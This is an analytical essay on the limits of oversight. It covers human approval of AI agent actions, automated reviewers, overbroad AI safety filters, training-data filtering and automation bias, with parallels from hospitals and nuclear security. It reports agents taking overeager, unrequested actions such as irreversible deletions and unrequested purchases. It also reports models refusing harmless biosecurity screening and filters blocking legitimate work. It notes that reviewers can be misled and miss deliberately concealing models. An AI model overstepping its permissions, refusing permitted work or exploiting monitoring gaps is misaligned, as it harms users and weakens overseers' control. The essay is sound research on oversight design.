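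If the drop does come from fatigue, a tool that prompts users less often could be safer. Suppose one tool prompts users about every command, and they catch only 5% of dangerous commands that come up after 50 prompts. Another tool prompts them so rarely that they still catch 17% of the dangerous commands they see. Even if the second tool failed to flag half of the dangerous commands, users would catch 8.5% of the total. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly finds, using a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, that the safest policy is to ask about only some actions. The study didn't test real reviewers, so this result depends on the model's assumptions about fatigue.

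A smaller experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

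| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts about unrequested actions that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who decided every time, but let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. The share blocked includes actions stopped by "never" rules, so the difference isn't just due to stricter people choosing "never" and dropping out of the last column. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this.

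The comparison has two weaknesses. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, and some people may have welcomed an action they hadn't requested. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the approval rates are still 32% for those who decided every time and 61% for those who wrote rules.

In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved nearly half of them. The remaining failures came from people's answers to the automated reviewer's prompts.

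Human reviewers look better in a browser game, though this is weak evidence. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports results from more than 40,000 plays in which people approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. Mean accuracy was 66.3%, and the average player missed about one threat in three. Players also blocked many safe commands. For example, they denied a routine command to clear out old build files 45% of the time. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

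About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew they were being tested. A programmer at work might not see a dangerous command for weeks, so players had much more reason to be suspicious. That probably partly explains why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Players missed more threats toward the end of a session, but they may have been rushing before time ran out.

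### A second agent as the reviewer

OpenAI's replacement for the prompts, Auto-review, sends each request to leave the sandbox to a separate agent. That agent approves or denies the request based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effects of the action. If it denies the request, it gives Codex a reason so that Codex can try something safer. Repeated denials stop the session.

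Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results with 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, users would have faced 720 interruptions instead of three.

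The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful, or how many of the seven denials were false alarms. In a separate OpenAI test, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager behavior, such as irreversibly deleting something without the user's permission. If that rate carried over to real work and all seven denials were correct, the reviewer would have missed about one harmful action in the 10,000. But developers write synthetic examples with known dangers in mind, and real cases may be harder to recognize.

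It is also unclear how many of the human approvals were mistakes. OpenAI measured usability on requests that its users had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. If tired users had approved some harmful actions, a reviewer that also approved those actions would score better on this measure than one that blocked them. The 0.9% that Auto-review denied could include both unnecessary blocks and user mistakes that it caught.

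OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and says its own testers found ways to mislead it. Auto-review also doesn't review what Codex does inside the sandbox, and OpenAI doesn't present it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Other companies have built similar reviewers. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer in Cursor, a coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. These rates don't show whether it is stricter than OpenAI's reviewer, because each company sends its reviewer a different selection of actions.

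Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real overeager actions. The reviewer missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the reviewer was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The later experiment with paid testers suggests that few people are that careful.

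Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. A model graded the harm. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the users or their work, but it is in the same direction as the experiment's result.

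An automated reviewer can also repeat mistakes that people made when answering the prompts it replaces. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. If that earlier approval was a careless click, the reviewer would be relying on a check that never happened, like the doctor who trusts a false barcode record. Anthropic removed one source of these errors by making its reviewer ignore standing approvals as broad as the "python" rule. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this will help only if they read more carefully than its testers did.

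## What does a filter cost when it blocks the wrong thing?

People often click past warnings and prompts, so hospitals and AI companies sometimes block the action instead. A block works even on people who don't read it, but it also stops people with a good reason to go ahead. A randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals measured both effects.

### A drug alert that changed prescribing and delayed treatment

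Warfarin, a blood thinner, is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together. To test whether software could do better, Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to either the usual phone call or an alert that blocked the second order.

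Strom and Schinnar (2011) explain in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that the alert was almost a hard stop. Clinicians could get around it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a certain type of pneumonia. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts. The same was true of only 13.5% of the 148 orders in the control group that would have triggered an alert. The alert's effect declined steadily after the first three months, but the two groups still differed at the end.

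Each month the researchers also looked for patients who had gone without a drug they needed because of the alert, and they found four in all. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The university's ethics board considered these delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from the control group.

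The four patients had no recorded infection or clot that the delays could have caused, so the trial showed that the alert put patients at risk, but not that it injured anyone. The alert appeared for 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay. The researchers looked only for delays that the alert had caused, so there is no matching figure for the control group, where a pharmacist's phone call might also cause delays. They also did not check how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. Strom and Schinnar therefore could not tell whether the alert did more good than harm.

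The trial's measure counted some failures as successes. It recorded a success whenever a doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, whether the doctor had dropped a dangerous order or given up on an antibiotic the patient urgently needed. An AI developer who reports only how many suspicious requests a filter stops has the same problem, because that number can include legitimate requests.

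Penn Medicine reported in 2010 that the two hospitals had gone back to having a pharmacist call any clinician who ordered both drugs. A pharmacist can ask how badly the patient needs the antibiotic, which the alert could not do.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies. Almost all found that alerts improved prescribing, and most of those that followed patients also found a benefit, so Strom's trial alone is not a case against drug alerts in general. The review mentions one other study with a bad outcome, in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

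### Choosing a threshold

Filters on AI requests and outputs usually block whatever scores above a threshold. Suppose a filter screens 100,000 biology questions, and 100 of them come from people trying to make a weapon. The developer can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (low threshold) | 95 of 100 | 19,980 of 99,900 (20%) |
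| Lenient (high threshold) | 80 of 100 | 1,998 of 99,900 (2%) |

The strict setting stops 15 more harmful questions and wrongly blocks 17,982 more harmless ones, or about 1,200 for each extra harmful question it stops. It is the better choice if answering one harmful question would do more damage than 1,200 wrong blocks. That could easily be true if the answer might help start an epidemic. Stopping the question prevents less damage if a weapon maker can find the same answer elsewhere, which weakens the case for the strict setting. Wrong blocks also do less damage if blocked users still get a decent answer from another model, which strengthens it.

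Anthropic calls the harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks on purpose a "safety margin". Widening the margin gives more assurance that the filter will catch harmful requests, but also causes more wrong blocks.

A more accurate filter can reduce both kinds of error. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier generation of Anthropic's filters refused little ordinary traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test written for graduate-level experts. Among classifiers equally resistant to attack, larger ones generally made fewer of these mistakes. The researchers concluded that the high rate on expert questions came mainly from the classifiers' limited ability, which should improve.

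Anthropic later split the filter into two stages. The first stage uses little compute and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing it, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without users noticing. The Philadelphia hospitals' phone call works similarly, with a pharmacist as the second stage.

Models themselves can also refuse harmless work, including safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for dangerous designs. The table gives the share of sequences each model refused to assess.

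| Model | Refused to assess toxins | Refused to assess benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Haiku complied with the screening requests but was not a good screener. Its only verdict other than "allow" was against a benign sequence, because the sequence contained invalid codes. Sonnet and Opus refused toxins more often than benign sequences, so their refusals are some evidence that a sequence is a toxin. But a laboratory that treated every refusal as a detection would have held up more than a third of the benign sequences it gave to Sonnet.

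### What developers count as a wrong block

Published refusal rates can look much better than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released that September, reports that it refused none of a set of sensitive but harmless requests without a system prompt. With the instructions that Anthropic's consumer site adds, it refused 0.34%. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters it uses in production, so the figures measure the model's own caution. A user's chance of being blocked could be much higher.

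Anthropic uses the term "false positive" for blocks that the classifier is not intended to make. If a vaccine researcher asks about growing a virus and the rules forbid all such questions, the block doesn't count as an error, even though the researcher loses the help. Only narrower rules would reduce this loss, because a perfectly accurate classifier would still block the question.

### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

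Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Other filters covered frontier AI development and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Developers who used Fable through its programming interface got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up their own fallback.

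Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions that triggered these filters at under 5% on average, but the rate could differ widely between professions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist could have hit the filter nearly every time while most other people never saw it. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the filters also stopped some users' sessions partway through a task.

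Security specialists complained too. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable rejected even innocuous tasks "like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that asking the model to write secure code triggered the filter. These individual complaints don't show how often such blocks happened. But if the filter makes it harder to write secure code, some programmers may write less secure code, and the resulting flaws would be facilitated errors.

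Anthropic later measured the problem on real traffic by sampling security-related sessions from older models and having a model pick out the purely defensive ones, such as fixing a known flaw. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, though still more than Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 also lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, but not compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers more often have to work without it.

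Fable 5.1's filters probably also reduce its performance on ordinary technical work. Fable has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, a version with looser filters for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 programming and engineering tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error, so chance could explain it but probably doesn't. Some of the tasks involve computational biology, where the filters are most likely to activate.

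A filter that switches users to a fallback model can give them a worse-behaved assistant. When Anthropic ran its automated behavior tests with the filters on, it found that switching to an older model made behavior slightly worse on several measures, because the older model was less aligned. The filters switch to the older model because it is less able to help someone do serious harm.

The filters have also had benefits. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because of a technique for bypassing its safeguards. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, and access resumed in July.

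In August Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules with expert advice and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now get through. Anthropic still describes the model as unusable for professional biology research and drug development, because the filter covers virology, toxicology and molecular design.

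### Hidden limits on AI research

At first, Fable 5 handled requests about frontier AI development differently, with no notice to users and no fallback. Anthropic instead reduced the quality of the model's help, for example by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay by a researcher who builds open models, accepted the visible filters as legitimate but attacked the hidden one. The researcher could no longer trust the model for professional work. The concern is reasonable, because a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard has limited it. Someone measuring how well AI can help with safety research might record a score that is too low and never find out why.

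Anthropic apologized within days and made these limits visible, with a fallback like the other limits. TheZvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible filter to find its edges, so it needs a wider margin and will block more harmless requests. Anthropic had chosen the hidden version partly because it could be narrower. Visible limits are still better for researchers, because they can repeat a blocked request on another model but can't correct a result they don't know is wrong.

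### Filters on training data

A filter on training data also gives users no sign that it has removed something. The best-known example is C4, a large collection of web pages that Google assembled to train language models. Its builders discarded every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted a sample of the pages the list had removed into topic groups. Only about 31% of the pages fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science or law. The researchers also labeled pages by dialect with an automated classifier and found that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English.

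The word list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers sampled removed pages that contained "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove. But a word list can't distinguish those pages from a support group's website that uses the same words, so a model trained on the remaining pages learns from less of the ordinary writing by and about these groups.

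Newer filters for dangerous knowledge are more selective. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a list of terms only to find suspicious documents, then used a classifier to choose which to remove. Models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the filtered text had much less knowledge of biological threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training meant to restore the knowledge. This is strong evidence for filtering training data, especially for models that anyone can download and retrain, because users can easily remove a filter on requests from those models.

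The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. A well-prepared attacker can exploit this, but it also limits the harm the filter does to legitimate users. A toxicologist, for example, can give the model a textbook chapter that the filter removed from the training data.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering individual tokens weakened the targeted ability as much as filtering whole documents, but did less damage to abilities they wanted to keep. With token filtering, a model can still learn from the rest of a useful book that contains a hazardous passage.

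Removing more toxic text from training data may not produce a better model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of ordinary text and posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress afterward with less damage to other abilities. A developer who judged the training data by the model's output before suppression would have chosen a cleaner mixture and ended up with a worse trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving other abilities. The models had about a billion parameters, so the best mixture for a frontier model may differ.

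These results suggest that a filter's side effects depend on what the model is supposed to do. It may be acceptable for a general assistant to lack information on how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but a model that moderates a forum has to recognize abuse.

### Who pays, and where blocked users go

A single threshold for everyone can place most of the wrong blocks on one group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with scores calibrated so that a given score means the same probability of harm in two groups. Harmful cases are more common in group A. At a shared threshold, the test wrongly flags 26.7% of harmless cases in group A but only 9.3% in group B, although the share of flags that are correct is similar (73.1% and 68.5%).

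Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of flags that are real shows why. If v is that share, p the base rate and r the catch rate, the false-alarm rate is f = r × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v. When v is about the same in both groups, a higher p raises f unless the filter catches a smaller share of that group's harmful cases. Lowering group B's threshold raises its false-alarm rate to 26.9%, which is equal treatment but leaves group B's harmless members worse off.

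Harmless questions from biologists and security defenders score highly because they contain the same words and methods as harmful ones, even though the people asking may be no more likely than anyone else to mean harm. The effect is still similar, and it falls on the people whose work could do most to prevent epidemics and break-ins.

Anthropic addresses this by giving vetted users looser filters. Its Life Sciences Verification Program does this for biology professionals, and a separate program covers security work. These programs should help staff at established institutions, but students and independent researchers may find it harder to prove who they are. Anyone who needs an answer today has to wait for approval.

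Some blocked users will presumably switch to a model with fewer safeguards, much as nurses work around a scanner that won't read a wristband. There is little evidence on how many do. The Interconnects essay claims that Anthropic's restrictions gave new motivation to people building open models, which users can modify and run without the developer's filters, but this is one advocate's impression of colleagues and doesn't show how many users switched. A fallback model reduces the incentive to leave because the user still gets an answer, and the company continues to monitor the model that provides it.

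### Why developers accept the cost

Anthropic says it made the biology filter broad mainly because misuse could be catastrophic and because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Its tests give some support to the concern about misuse. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's weights, to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists. There were only six teams and the task was defensive, but a model that can substitute for scarce expertise could also help an attacker.

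The second reason is strong if the alternative was no release. Biologists who used Anthropic's apps could still get answers from Opus 4.8, as they could before the launch, while programmers and writers gained a better model. The reason is weaker for users whose sessions stopped midway and for developers whose software received refusals it wasn't built to handle.

It also weakens with time. Anthropic removed about 85% of the biology fallbacks within two months of launch, and says it still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. Most of the original blocks were therefore a temporary drawback of releasing early. The blocks on professional virology and toxicology are a lasting policy, and to justify them Anthropic has to show that they prevent more harm than the lost research would have prevented.

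## Do people check less when a tool is also checking?

A filter blocks a question whether or not anyone is paying attention. Most other safeguards also rely on people to check, and they may do so less carefully because the tool is there. In Philadelphia, late allergy warnings encouraged doctors to leave allergy checks to pharmacists.

This tendency, called automation bias, can lead to two kinds of error. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the tool gave no warning, and an error of commission is following a wrong warning or suggestion. An experiment can measure how often people make the same errors without the tool.

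### Students prescribing with wrong alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave nine simulated cases to 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each case had a short patient history and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. Every student had three cases with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with none, and the researchers randomized which cases got which alerts. Correct alerts warned about the dangerous drug, while in the cases with incorrect alerts the software warned about a safe drug and did not warn about the dangerous one.

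Students could open a standard drug reference from the ordering screen at any time. The researchers said that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and told students to always double-check. In the cases without alerts, students knew that no software was checking their orders. The table gives the share of cases in which students made each error.

| Alerts | Missed the dangerous order (omission) | Left out a safe drug (commission) |
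|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts eliminated about five sixths of the missed orders. With incorrect alerts, the same students did worse than with no software, missing the dangerous order in about 29 more cases per 100 and leaving out a safe drug in about 57 more. These are clearly facilitated errors, because the experiment compared the students' performance with and without the software, a comparison that studies of overridden alerts lack.

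The increase in missed orders may overstate what happens when a tool gives no warning. Each case with incorrect alerts also contained a false alarm, and a student who had just dealt with one warning may have assumed the list had no other problems. The experiment can't separate the effect of the false alarm from the effect of the missing warning.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how reliable such alerts have to be. If the alerts are correct in a share q of cases, students would miss 8.3q + 77.8(1 − q) percent of the dangerous orders. This is less than the 49.1% they missed unaided if q is above about 0.41. The alerts would have to be correct in about 96% of cases to keep students from leaving out more safe drugs than they did unaided. Both estimates assume that students would trust unreliable alerts as much as the ones in the study, which is doubtful. Still, software could prevent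 many dangerous orders while depriving some patients of drugs they need.

Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases significantly changed the effect of the incorrect alerts. The result for interruptions is surprising, since most wrong-patient orders follow one. A 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to AI more when its advice is harder to verify. This is compatible with the result for longer cases, because the students could look up any drug in the same reference however long the case was.

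The participants were students, no real patients were at risk, and only seven of the students had any training in electronic prescribing. Without the tool's help, they missed half of the dangerous orders. Experienced doctors would presumably miss fewer, so their performance could fall further if they stopped checking, but they would also be better at recognizing false alarms.

### Experienced readers and trained physicians

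Experience helps, but studies of doctors suggest that it doesn't solve the problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%.

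The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so these results don't show how many of these mistakes they would have made without one. Some mammograms may also have been hard to rate.

A randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the unmodified recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

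Three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who was in which group. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score.

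The training didn't fully protect the physicians from flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it shows that doctors did worse with flawed advice than with good advice, but not that they did worse than doctors working alone.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI advice. Incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, according to the review, though this presumably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. As in the prescribing experiment, the net effect of the advice therefore depends on how often it is right. Showing users the reasons for the advice doesn't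 consistently help, according to the review, and can increase their trust in wrong recommendations.

### Two relaxed checkers and one careful one

People can also check less carefully because other people are checking. After the September 11 attacks, US officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that such efforts could increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

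*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarizes Sagan's three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. One accident can disable several backups at once, as when damage to part of a DC-10's fuselage cut all three of its hydraulic lines. People may take more risks because they feel protected. They may also check less carefully if they know others are checking, which Sagan calls shirking.

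Adding a second checker could let more errors through if both checkers put in less effort as a result. Suppose one careful checker misses 10% of errors. Two such checkers working independently would together miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. But if each relaxes and misses 40%, together they miss 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%, which is worse than the one careful checker. The pair does better than that checker as long as each misses less than about 32%, the square root of 10%.

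Far less relaxation is enough to do harm if the checkers share blind spots. Suppose one error in ten is invisible to anyone using a certain screen, and a careful checker catches all the others. Two checkers who each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent. If both use that screen, they miss the invisible 10% plus about 1% more, for a total of about 11%, which is more than one careful checker would miss alone.

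NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft. Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash, but this is only a guess, since reviewers who all relied on the same drawing could have missed the mistake however hard they looked.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that Sagan's conclusion depends on how much people relax, for which there was no public data. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried milder assumptions, in which each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from these assumptions.

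| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even under Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps. Bunn finds the milder versions more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think each guard becomes useless. He also points out that a facility with a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, and that guards who expect to win are less likely to run away.

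In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Shirking made the system inefficient and worsened the damage from infiltrators among the guards, and infiltrators become more likely as the force grows. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security. The simulation suggests that shirking is most dangerous in combination with another weakness, but it can't show how much real guards relax.

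In AI oversight, how much is lost when people check less also depends on how well they checked before. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did, so it would be an improvement even if people like them stopped checking altogether. Checking less is a bigger risk where people do careful work that the tool can't match.

### Losing the ability to oversee

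A person who relaxes while a tool is checking can start paying attention again when the tool is gone, but won't be able to check well if they have lost the skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with AI agents makes people both less attentive and less skilled. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

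People who use agents have to do their own work and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. Some programmers, for instance, assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Approval fatigue makes this worse. Meanwhile, the agent does the tasks that would have kept users in practice, and newcomers may never learn them, so when something unusual goes wrong, there may be nobody who can recognize it.

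Mitchell and colleagues add that developers could make the problem worse by treating users' approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals could produce agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. Careful review would then become even less likely. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and didn't test it.

The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite decades of research on automation, programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, and early evidence that people writing essays with a language model have lower brain connectivity. A brain measurement taken during essay writing doesn't show that someone has become worse at catching an agent's mistakes. To show that, researchers would have to test the same overseers without AI, before and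 after months of using it.

People might adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and the user has to follow a long plan as it unfolds. This difference should make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupt the agent more often seem to have adapted at least partly.

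Mitchell and colleagues' proposed remedies include having overseers write down their own judgment before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one could take a break or be retrained. They acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

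### Review that exists on paper

An organization may not notice when its overseers stop being effective, because the review step still formally exists. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review can become nominal if reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge a system. This paper is also an opinion piece, and it gives no estimate of how often this happens.

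"Calibration debt" is a term for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Each good result makes people rely on the system more, and serious failures may be too rare to correct this. For example, if a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer handles 20 cases a day, the reviewer will see an error about once every ten working weeks, and by then approving may be a habit.

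Review in name only, like a permission prompt nobody reads, adds errors if managers rely on it in place of another safeguard. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people making high-stakes decisions write a justification in their own words. That would be harder to do without thinking than clicking a button, though a hurried reviewer could paste the same sentence every time or ask an AI model to write it.

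### Code review when output doubled

Software companies offer some of the best evidence on how human review changes in practice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, or proposed changes to the code. Active developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI was writing about 90% of them, according to the company's labels.

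The share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, about half of pull requests received a human approval with no comment.

Much of this was probably due to volume, though it looks like people relaxing because a tool is also checking. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have done the same amount of detailed review while the amount of code grew. Without the AI reviewer, the company might have had to slow down or let even more code through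 unread.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related pattern in public code from 224 organizations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. Human comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026, they were at 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI and 46% for the others. Reviewers commented less on both kinds, so whether AI wrote the code can't be the whole explanation, although some developers may have left no trace of their AI use.

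The company's code didn't get noticeably worse by the measures He and colleagues had. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, called reverts, declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because they should have risen if the loss of human review had let through many serious mistakes that staff soon discovered.

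But a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem and chooses to undo the change. The measure misses security holes that nobody has found or that a developer fixes with new code, as well as code that works today but is hard to maintain. If fewer people read the code, they may also notice fewer reasons to revert it. Even if the share of changes reverted stays the same, the number of reverts grows with the number of changes. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reverts rose 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

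### Diffused responsibility in teams of agents

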